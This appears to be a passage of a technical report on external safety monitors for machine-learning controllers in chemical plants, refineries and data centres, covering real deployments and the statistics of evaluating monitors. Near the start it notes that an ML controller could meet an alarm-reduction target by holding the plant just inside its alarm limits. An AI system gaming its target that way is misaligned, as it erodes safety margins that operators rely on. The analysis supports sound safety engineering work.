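*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes seven development projects. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency, they are based on actual assessments under the Japanese guidelines. Two recommend operating parameters, and the other five predict or detect wear and faults.

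All seven use the council's drawing with three paths to the plant. In six of them, the box for the external safety mechanism contains only the council's examples, such as "monitoring with rule-based indicators". That label doesn't specify a risk indicator, threshold or corrective action. The council published the fuller records separately, so the missing details don't prove that the companies had no monitor.

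ENEOS and Preferred Networks planned an ML component that would read flows, temperatures, pressures and liquid levels, predict product properties, and set the operating parameters without an operator's approval. As safety measures, the plan required the component's output to stay within the range of safe operation and the system to report "this is an unknown field" when conditions lay outside its training data.

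Both measures were quality requirements for the ML component, so neither counts as an external monitor unless separate software enforces it. The notice can also fail to appear, because the system may mistake unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones. The companies aimed only to reduce the rate of such mistakes "to a certain level". If a plant spends 20 hours a month in unfamiliar conditions and the system misses 5 per cent of that time, the AI runs outside its training for an hour a month without any notice. The output limit would still apply during that hour, with interlocks and safety valves as the last protection.

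One of the project's performance targets could make the plant less safe. ENEOS and Preferred Networks wanted to bring the number of alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible. An ML component can do this by steadying the plant, but it can also do it by holding the plant just inside the alarm limits, which would leave a smaller safety margin.

The control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR chose an advisory system for a distillation column. The developers trained its ML component by reinforcement learning in a simulator and tested it on a year of data from the real plant. The system suggested energy-saving settings within a limited range, and the operator judged whether each one was appropriate.

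Only the engineering company JGC named a specific monitor, its "existing corrosion calculation logic". JGC's ML component predicts how fast pipes corrode, using data such as flow, temperature and acidity. Maintenance engineers see the prediction on a dashboard and may replace a pipe or ask operators to change the operation. The component does not set operating parameters itself.

Suppose a pipe can lose another 3 mm of wall before it becomes unsafe. If the ML component predicts a loss of 0.3 mm a year and the conventional calculation gives 0.5 mm, the pipe has ten years left by the first estimate and six by the second. A conservative monitor would use the six-year estimate. The council's summary doesn't explain how JGC combines the two results.

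JGC wanted machine learning because engineers didn't know enough about how changes in operation affect corrosion. The conventional calculation may therefore be least reliable as a monitor where the ML component most needs checking. Pipe wall measurements would be a better check there, if engineers take them often enough.

### From advice to direct control in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa and JSR moved from machine-learning recommendations to direct machine-learning control of a distillation column within a year. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves affect the liquid level and the use of waste heat. Rain and sudden temperature changes disturbed the column so much that the existing automatic control couldn't compensate, so operators set the valves by hand.

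Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the companies introduced the AI in stages. The AI first learned in a simulator. Operators then typed its recommended valve settings into the control system themselves. Finally, the AI controlled both valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers tested the AI before the direct run, first on past operating data, including periods with problems, and then on live data. They checked whether its control was stable, whether the product met specification, and whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. During the run, the plant relied on its existing interlocks and other safety functions, and staff had a plan for AI malfunctions.

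A monitor would act between those advance tests and the interlocks. Yokogawa describes the plant's safety functions only in general terms, so it is unclear whether any of them checked the AI's valve settings before those settings took effect. The people involved knew the concept of such a monitor, since JSR's Masataka Masutani and Yokogawa's Keiichiro Kobuchi had both served on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

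Plant staff said they weren't worried about the AI because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could return to normal control at any time. For these two valves, though, normal control had meant an operator working by hand, so the fallback is a person who gets less practice the longer the AI runs. One employee also said that a human can't operate both valves at once, the way the AI does. Operators would need regular training for this fallback to remain dependable.

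Human supervision was difficult even during the first run. Operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They could see that the moves were unusual but couldn't tell whether they were dangerous. A state check with an explicit limit for the liquid level would have given them a clearer reason to stop the AI or leave it running.

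The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in total. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI kept the column stable through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used 40 per cent less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's business, formally adopted the AI in March 2023, and Yokogawa later described it as a routine part of operations.

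The company's statement that "no problems were observed" is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. If a year passes without a dangerous recommendation, the true rate could still be as high as about three a year, at 95 per cent confidence. It would take about three years without a dangerous recommendation to support the rate of one a year assumed for the example reactor. The statement also omits how often operators or safety functions corrected the AI, so the absence of problems may partly be due to those corrections.

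Yokogawa's accounts also differ on which version of the AI produced the result. The 2023 announcement says that the same control model could remain in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown. The later account says that a new, more stable version began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown. Perhaps the old version still worked and the companies chose to improve it. If the model did change, the 35 days of experience with the first version are weaker evidence about the second.

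The plant's staff would like to use the AI for polymerisation, the step that turns butadiene into rubber. Polymerisation would be harder to monitor because it releases heat and can run away. A record of steady distillation would provide little evidence that the AI could be used safely for polymerisation.

### ENEOS's two units in Kawasaki

ENEOS and Preferred Networks carried out their plan for direct control at the Kawasaki refinery, where their AI began running a butadiene extraction unit continuously in January 2023. They had first run a two-day trial, which they announced in December 2021, and then repeated tests. According to ENEOS (2023), the AI uses 363 sensors for its predictions, monitors 13 key quantities and adjusts nine valves at the same time.

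A year later, the companies put an AI system in charge of a much larger unit, which distils crude oil. The system monitors 930 sensors and 24 key quantities and adjusts 13 valves (ENEOS, 2024). It also handles changes in throughput and in the type of crude oil. A monitor's limits may have to change at those times too.

Rules for a monitor become harder to write as the number of valves grows. With two valves, as in Yokkaichi, engineers need to consider the combined effect of one pair. Nine valves form 36 pairs and 13 form 78, not counting combinations of three or more. The valves in many pairs will hardly affect each other, but engineers have to establish which ones do. For a unit with 9 or 13 valves, limits on measured temperatures, pressures and levels would be easier to maintain than a complete set of rules for valve settings.

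ENEOS says that both systems are more efficient than manual operation, but its announcements don't quantify the improvement. They also don't mention any safety checks, though the output limit and the "unknown field" notice from the 2021 plan may be in use.

Other ENEOS tools could provide part of a monitor. In a February progress report to a Japanese council on smart industrial safety, ENEOS (2024) lists a tool for detecting abnormal conditions, in use at all its sites, and another for predicting them, in use at three. Either could serve as a state check on the AI-run units if it were allowed to limit the AI. In the report, ENEOS doesn't connect either tool with automatic operation.

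ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an undated company page, describes both Kawasaki systems as in regular operation. The partners had planned to extend the technology to other refineries and sell it to other companies. ENEOS Holdings' *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group*, an interview from February 2026, highlights the crude oil unit but names no further unit under AI control. The expansion it mentions is in AI for maintenance, planned for nine refineries.

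Cost may be one reason for the slow spread. In its 2024 progress report, ENEOS asked the government to consider long-term subsidies because it expected difficult AI projects, such as automatic plant operation, to take many years. Building a separate monitor for each unit would add to the cost, although rules based on common equipment limits could be reused.

### Google's data-centre cooling

DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) gives one of the clearest public descriptions of a separate check. It predates the Japanese guidelines and comes from outside the process industries. In 2016, Google and its sister company DeepMind introduced an AI system that recommended settings for cooling data centres. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies let the AI control the cooling directly, and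 the 2018 article describes this later arrangement.

Every five minutes, the AI in Google's cloud read data from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions, and the system checked the best remaining action against safety constraints that the operators had defined. The data centre's local control system then checked the action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

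The second check closely resembles a proposal check by an external monitor. It ran in a different system from the AI, and the local operators kept control of the limits. If the cloud software sent a forbidden setting because of a programming error, the local system could still reject it.

Google also had a conventional fallback controller. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the data centre's existing rules then took over the cooling. This is more reliable than returning to manual control, because the rules work just as well after months without use, provided someone keeps them up to date.

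DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent after some months of direct control. It had restricted the AI to a narrower range than the AI could have used, giving up some savings for safety. The companies then took the approach to other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live experiments at two commercial sites.

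Cooling a data centre is easier to keep safe than running a chemical reactor. Too little cooling can damage servers or shut them down, but turning the cooling up is nearly always safe. A chemical plant may have no single setting that is safe in every situation, as the explosion at Mitsui Chemicals showed. A chemical plant's monitor would need a state check and a carefully chosen fallback as well as Google's two lists of constraints.

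### Evonik and Honeywell in 2026

Evonik reported results in November 2026 for COMPAS, an advisory system used by its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One application is the production of 1-butene, a chemical raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar substances. Within seconds, COMPAS recommends an efficient way to run the plant and displays it on a dashboard for the operator, who makes the final decision.

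In the first applications, steam consumption per unit of product fell by about 6 per cent during operation, and carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8 per cent. The team forecasts long-term savings of 9 to 18 per cent.

Evonik Oxeno's engineers first built a conventional simulation and validated it against data from the real plant. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained the AI on the results, which include conditions that have rarely or never occurred in the plant. But a monitor for COMPAS shouldn't rely on the same simulation, because the monitor and COMPAS would then share the simulation's errors.

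Operators of such plants often keep the product well inside its specification, which uses extra energy. COMPAS also reduces this margin by finding settings closer to the specification limit. The margin protects quality, so reducing it isn't dangerous in itself, but engineers should check whether it also kept the equipment away from a safety limit.

Honeywell's system for the plastics producer Borouge International is at an earlier stage. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at the Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. The platform makes recommendations and automated decisions, and its AI agents are supposed to detect and correct abnormal situations on the operator's behalf.

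The June 2026 announcement mentions only the "potential" for a significant increase in efficiency, and Borouge still plans to demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to extend it. Honeywell's statement that the platform "brings autonomous control rooms into production" therefore goes beyond the evidence. A Borouge executive's claim to the petrochemical industry's first autonomous AI operations also goes beyond the evidence, because AI had already controlled the butadiene units in Yokkaichi and Kawasaki for years.

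Correcting abnormal situations is harder for an ML component than saving energy in normal operation. Faults are rare, so there is less real data to learn from, and a wrong response can make them worse. Honeywell also expects the platform to let less experienced operators run plants. Those operators would be less able to recognise a bad decision, so the plant would depend more on its conventional checks.

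### The incident record

None of these deployments has a documented case of a monitor stopping a dangerous ML recommendation or failing to stop one. The companies' accounts do not describe a near miss either. The calls from nervous operators in Yokkaichi come closest, but nothing suggests that the column was in danger.

The lack of reported problems is weak evidence that the systems are safe. The accounts are mostly announcements, in which companies have little reason to discuss problems. A working monitor also prevents the accidents that would lead to public investigations. Investigators documented in detail how the protections failed at Buncefield only because the depot exploded.

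Research papers document monitor interventions better than these plants do. *Narrow and Deep*, for example, reports how many commands its safety layer rejected and why. Similar counts from plant owners would show whether a monitor ever acts and whether it mostly blocks safe recommendations.

### Direct control, advice and published evidence

| System | Use | Checks described in public | Published results |
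|---|---|---|---|
| JGC corrosion prediction | Advice to maintenance engineers | Conventional corrosion calculation | Project description only |
| Yokkaichi distillation column | Advice at first, direct since 2022 | Tests before use, interlocks, operators able to stop the AI | 40% less steam, "no problems" in almost a year |
| ENEOS butadiene unit | Direct since 2023 | Output limit and "unknown field" notice in the 2021 plan | More efficient than manual operation, no figure |
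| ENEOS crude oil unit | Direct since 2024 | None named in the announcement | More stable and efficient than manual operation, no figure |
| Google cooling | Advice at first, direct by 2018 | Two lists of constraints, conventional fallback | About 30% less energy |
| Evonik Oxeno COMPAS | Advice to operators | Operator decides | About 6% less steam |
| Honeywell at Borouge | Proof of concept with automated decisions | Unclear | Potential gains only |

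The percentages don't show which system performs best, because each is measured from a different baseline. The 40 per cent in Yokkaichi is relative to manual control of one column's liquid level, while Evonik's 6 per cent is the reduction in steam used per unit of product. None of the figures measures safety.

Advisory use can be temporary. Yokogawa and Google both began with advice and moved to direct control once operators had experience with the recommendations. This move removes part of the check, because operators no longer have to approve each setting. Google described a second automatic check that replaces their approval. For the Japanese units under direct control, public accounts don't establish whether a comparable check is applied to the AI's settings before they reach the valves.

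## How can one tell whether a monitor works?

To judge a monitor, an owner needs to know how many dangerous recommendations it stops, how many it misses, how often it intervenes unnecessarily, and how much time remains before harm when it acts. Energy savings do not measure any of this, because a plant can save energy for years even if its monitor has never stopped a dangerous recommendation.

### Counting hits, misses and unneeded interventions

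Suppose the ML component of the example reactor makes 10,000 recommendations over about five weeks, and 100 of them are dangerous, meaning they would bring the reactor to its 90 °C alarm if nobody intervened.

| Recommendation | Monitor stops it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 300 | 9,600 | 9,900 |

The monitor misses 10 per cent of the dangerous recommendations and blocks 3 per cent of the safe ones. Yet only 90 of its 390 interventions, or 23 per cent, were necessary, because safe recommendations far outnumber dangerous ones. Operators would see about 11 interventions a day, nearly nine of them unnecessary, and might start looking for ways around the monitor.

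If the ML component improved and made only 10 dangerous recommendations in 10,000, the monitor would stop about 9 of them and still block about 300 safe ones. Only about 3 per cent of its interventions would then be necessary, although the monitor had not changed.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The monitor judges 96.9 per cent of the recommendations correctly, but a monitor that never acted would score 99 per cent. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* warns that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other.

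Filling in the table for a real plant is difficult because a blocked recommendation never takes effect, so nobody sees whether it would have done harm. The survey calls this lack of a known right answer the oracle problem, and concludes that operators must record all the data for later assessment. An engineer could then simulate each blocked recommendation, starting from the plant's recorded state. Misses are harder to find because only 10 of the 9,610 accepted recommendations were dangerous. An engineer who simulated 300 of the accepted recommendations at random would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one miss.

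### Moving the threshold

Suppose the monitor predicts the temperature that each recommendation would eventually produce and blocks the recommendation if that temperature is above 88 °C. Its predictions are off by a few degrees because its estimate of heat removal is inexact, so it allows some dangerous recommendations and blocks some safe ones. Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as these invented counts show.

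| Limit | Dangerous stopped | Dangerous missed | Safe blocked | Share of interventions that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 86 °C | 99 | 1 | 1,890 | 5% |
| 87 °C | 96 | 4 | 840 | 10% |
| 88 °C | 90 | 10 | 300 | 23% |
| 89 °C | 78 | 22 | 90 | 46% |
| 90 °C | 61 | 39 | 20 | 75% |

A monitor that blocks everything never misses a dangerous recommendation, but it makes the ML component useless. Lowering the limit from 89 to 88 °C causes about 18 more unneeded interventions for each additional dangerous recommendation stopped. That number rises to 90 when the limit goes from 88 to 87 °C, and to 350 from 87 to 86 °C. A better estimate of the heat removal would reduce both missed dangerous recommendations and unneeded interventions, whereas changing the limit reduces one only by increasing the other.

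Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance across all possible thresholds as the probability that it gives a dangerous case a higher score than a safe one. For the monitor in the table this is about 0.98, which looks excellent even though 77 per cent of its interventions at 88 °C are unneeded. The number is useful for comparing designs, but a plant runs at one threshold and should judge the monitor at that threshold.

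### Warning time

An intervention that comes too late is no better than a miss. After the feed jump to 10.5 kg/min, the state check acts 56 minutes before the interlock, which is plenty of time. But suppose it warns of 90 dangerous events, 80 of them 50 minutes ahead and ten only 10 minutes ahead. The average warning time is about 46 minutes, yet an operator who needs 15 minutes to respond can deal with only 80 of the events. An owner should look at the shortest warning times as well as the average.

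Driving experiments set such a deadline explicitly. Terrosi and colleagues derived their limit of two seconds before a crash from the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the reaction time and the braking distance. *EvoEye* (2026) counts an unsafe scenario as detected only if the monitor gives a minimum number of consecutive warnings before the collision, so a single chance alert isn't enough.

Terrosi and colleagues treated every alert before their deadline as a false alarm. That would be wrong for a plant, where an early warning of a real problem is an advantage. Their false-alarm rate was between 0.4 and 1 per cent of the simulation steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps a second, even 0.5 per cent means about three false alarms a minute, which is why false-alarm rates need a unit of time.

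### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Simple counts treat every miss as equally harmful and every unneeded intervention as equally expensive. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that take the consequences into account:

- **Safety gain** = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)
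- **Residual hazard** = average of (safety with a perfect ML component − safety with the monitor)
- **Availability cost** = average of (performance without the monitor − performance with it)

"Safety" and "performance" are scores summed over everything that happens after a prediction, then averaged across situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the hazard of the ML component without a monitor.

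If every dangerous recommendation counts as 1 and every safe one as 0, the measures reduce to the earlier counts. The example monitor has a safety gain of 90/10,000, or 0.009, a residual hazard of 0.001 and an availability cost of 0.03.

The choice of score can change the verdict on whether a monitor works. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car on a city road, with a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke or sun glare. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly.

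| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When tested on single images, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors and rejected few good images, but it prevented only half of the car's accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80 per cent. A single false alarm was enough to end a drive, so even a low rate of false alarms per image ended many drives.

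If a monitor needlessly trims a reactor's feed from a safe 8.4 kg/min to 8.3 for five minutes, the reactor processes 0.5 kg less. If it instead switches to the fallback feed of 7.5 kg/min for an hour, the reactor processes 54 kg less. Each counts as one unneeded intervention, so an owner should add up the lost production as well as count the interventions.

Safety gain can even be negative. In the team's tests of emergency landings by drones, the monitor's rejection of a good landing area sometimes left only a worse one. A plant monitor that blocked an urgent cut in feed would also reduce safety.

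### The runway experiment of 2026

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applies these measures to monitors from different research traditions, grouped by the problem they look for. One group checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. Another looks for inputs unlike the training data, and a third looks for signs of failure inside the model or in its output.

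The experiment concerns aircraft landing, not industrial plants. A neural network had to locate the runway in 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. The operating-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against a permitted approach path. The unfamiliar-input monitor compared image properties such as brightness with those of the training images. The model-failure monitor compared the network's internal values with those of correct detections. Each figure is a share of all images.

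| Monitor | Errors stopped (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Correct results rejected (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model failure | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors stopped 48 per cent of the errors, nearly halving the hazard, but rejecting images at random would have done almost as well. The monitors rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have stopped 41 per cent of the errors. The model-failure monitor was clearly better than chance, since it stopped 20 per cent of the errors while rejecting 8 per cent of the correct results. According to the study, the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

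Another test added slight visual noise to the images. The network still got 68 per cent of them right, but the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected practically every image. Its residual hazard was zero, so it would look perfect to anyone who didn't also check the availability cost.

Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, had already found that most detectors of unfamiliar data raise many false alarms and miss many of the model's actual failures. An unfamiliar input is often harmless, and a familiar one can still cause an error. A plant monitor that limits a measured temperature has an easier task, because it checks the dangerous quantity itself. One therefore can't predict its performance from the runway figures, although the same three measures would apply.

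### What a run without failures proves

Call each dangerous recommendation that the monitor should stop a demand, and suppose the monitor fails on a fraction p of demands. It handles one demand with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n

If p were 0.1, the probability of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9^29, or 0.047. A monitor that misses 1 demand in 10 would therefore pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time. This is where the earlier figure of 29 demands comes from, for the claim at 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10. For a claim of fewer than 1 in 100, the test needs 299 demands, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. In general,

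n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

A claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes almost 3,000 demands.

If the monitor fails during the test and engineers repair it, they can keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that this is more conservative than starting again from zero. With one failure, the claim of fewer than 1 in 10 needs 46 demands in total instead of 29. A failure on the tenth demand leaves 36 to go, but a failure on the 25th leaves only 21, fewer than the 29 needed when starting from zero. A cautious assessor could therefore require at least 29 new successes in any case.

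The 95 per cent describes how rarely a bad monitor would pass the test. It isn't the probability that this monitor is good, which also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before the test. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference that includes such beliefs. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method assumes the least favourable case consistent with them.

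Suppose a review leaves engineers 80 per cent confident that the monitor misses at most 1 demand in 100. The least favourable case is an 80 per cent chance that it misses exactly 1 in 100 and a 20 per cent chance that it misses just over 1 in 10. Each success in testing multiplies the odds of the lower miss rate by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. After 17 successes, the probability that the monitor misses no more than 1 in 10 exceeds 95 per cent. Engineers who started only 50 per cent confident would need 31 successes, so a prior belief that weak does not reduce the testing required.

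### Where the demands come from

Real demands can be very rare. HSE guidance treats a safety function as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as it is routinely tested. At one demand a year, observing 29 demands would take 29 years, and observing 299 would take about three centuries.

Demands that come in quick succession are rarely independent. If a fouled cooler makes every recommendation dangerous and the monitor blocks 29 in a row within two and a half hours, those blocks are closer to one independent successful demand than to 29.

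The test demands must also be representative of those in the plant. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a learned component's failure rate as a sum over all inputs that cause an error, each weighted by how often it occurs in operation. A monitor's miss rate likewise depends on how often each kind of error occurs. If the monitor misses fouling errors more often than other errors, and fouling errors are rarer in the test than in the plant, the test will underestimate the miss rate.

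Simulation can supply 299 demands on the monitor in an afternoon, but the result holds only for the simulated plant. Repeating the simulation reduces the statistical uncertainty but does not correct errors in the plant model.

Retraining the ML component changes the mix of demands on the monitor, so earlier tests may no longer be representative. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence over from one version of a self-driving car to the next, assuming that the change was an improvement. Given the driving simulations of Terrosi and colleagues, engineers would have to show that the component and monitor together had improved.

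The 2026 study also describes staged deployment, in which use is limited at first and expands as the system builds a record of safe operation. For example, a plant could allow a new ML component to move the feed rate no more than 0.2 kg/min from its normal value during the first month.

### Which evidence reveals which failure

A formal proof can show that the monitor's program follows its rules for every possible input. For example, a faulty thermometer might send a special value that means "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, the test "greater than 88" is false for this value, so a carelessly written monitor would do nothing. A proof that covers invalid readings would expose this mistake, but it wouldn't reveal that 88 °C is the wrong limit or that the feed valve sticks. Proofs suit a monitor with a few explicit rules. For neural networks, Bensalem and colleagues found in 2023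 that such methods could handle only limited network sizes or few changing inputs, and they proposed statistical guarantees instead.

Engineers can test a monitor by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. They can freeze a thermometer reading, delay messages, stop the monitor's program or send a feed recommendation of 15 kg/min. Connecting the real monitor computer to a simulated reactor lets them repeat dangerous sequences without risk. Fault injection shows how the monitor responds to the faults they test, but not how often those faults occur or whether the engineers have missed any.

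Replaying a year of plant history tests the monitor on about 105,000 real moments, including noise, start-ups and changes of crude oil. This is a good way to find unneeded interventions. If the record includes an interlock trip, engineers can also see how much earlier the monitor would have acted. But the record contains few dangerous moments, and its settings came from operators or an older ML component. The recorded readings also don't change in response to the monitor's actions. If the monitor had cut the feed at noon, every later reading would have been different.

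Replay works better in a simulator, where the monitor can act. Terrosi and colleagues kept the monitor from braking until the last two seconds because an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the crash they wanted to test.

Engineers can also connect the monitor to the live plant without letting it intervene, so that it only records what it would have done. This trial reveals late or missing data and shows how the monitor responds to the current ML component's recommendations. The trial can't show whether a correction would have worked. Since the monitor doesn't protect the plant during the trial, the ML component should only advise, and operators should check each recommendation.

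Operating records are the only evidence that includes the real valves and operators and the monitor's effect on both, but they don't show which interventions were necessary. The same problem arises when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that only about one in five such takeovers had prevented a collision. Plant records also undercount failures that another protection corrected before anyone noticed.

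| Failure | Proof | Fault injection | Replay | Running without authority | Operating records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Limit assumes a clean cooler | No | If the test includes fouling | If fouling occurred | If fouling occurs | If fouling occurs |
| No response to a frozen thermometer | Only if the rules cover it | Yes | If it happened | If it happens | If it happens |
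| Too many unneeded interventions | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with later simulation |
| Feed valve too slow or stuck | No | If the test uses the real valve | No | No | Yes, when the monitor acts |

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims, the evidence for each claim, and arguments that connect the two. They also look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim may be false despite the evidence.

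For the example reactor, the main claim could be that the monitor stops at least 19 of every 20 dangerous recommendations from the current ML component. That would reduce them by the factor of 20 that, as described earlier, the owner needs. The case might divide this claim as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the known dangers | Hazard study, past accidents | The study overlooked cold starts |
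| The program follows the rules | Formal proof | The proof assumes valid readings |
| Measurements and corrections work | Fault injection, valve tests | The valve test took place with no flow |
| The monitor stops 19 of 20 dangerous recommendations | 59 simulated demands without a failure | The simulated cooler never fouls |
| Operators can live with the unneeded interventions | Replay, a month without authority | The plant didn't change crude oil that month |

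Small gaps in several claims add up. Suppose the rules cover 97 per cent of the dangerous recommendations, the measurements are good enough in 99 per cent of those cases, and the correction works in 99 per cent of the cases with good enough measurements. The monitor then stops 95.1 per cent of the dangerous recommendations, barely enough to support the main claim.

Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous monitors among the defeaters, because an intervention can itself make the wider system unsafe. Unneeded interventions therefore belong in the safety case as well as in the production figures. At the reactor, each one may disturb the units upstream, and frequent ones give operators a reason to switch the monitor off.

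The case should also list the events that require engineers to reopen it. These include changes to the ML component, the monitor or the plant, and any interlock trip caused by a recommendation that the monitor accepted. Such a trip is one of the few misses that engineers can observe directly, so they should add it to the count of misses before they repair the rule and resume testing.
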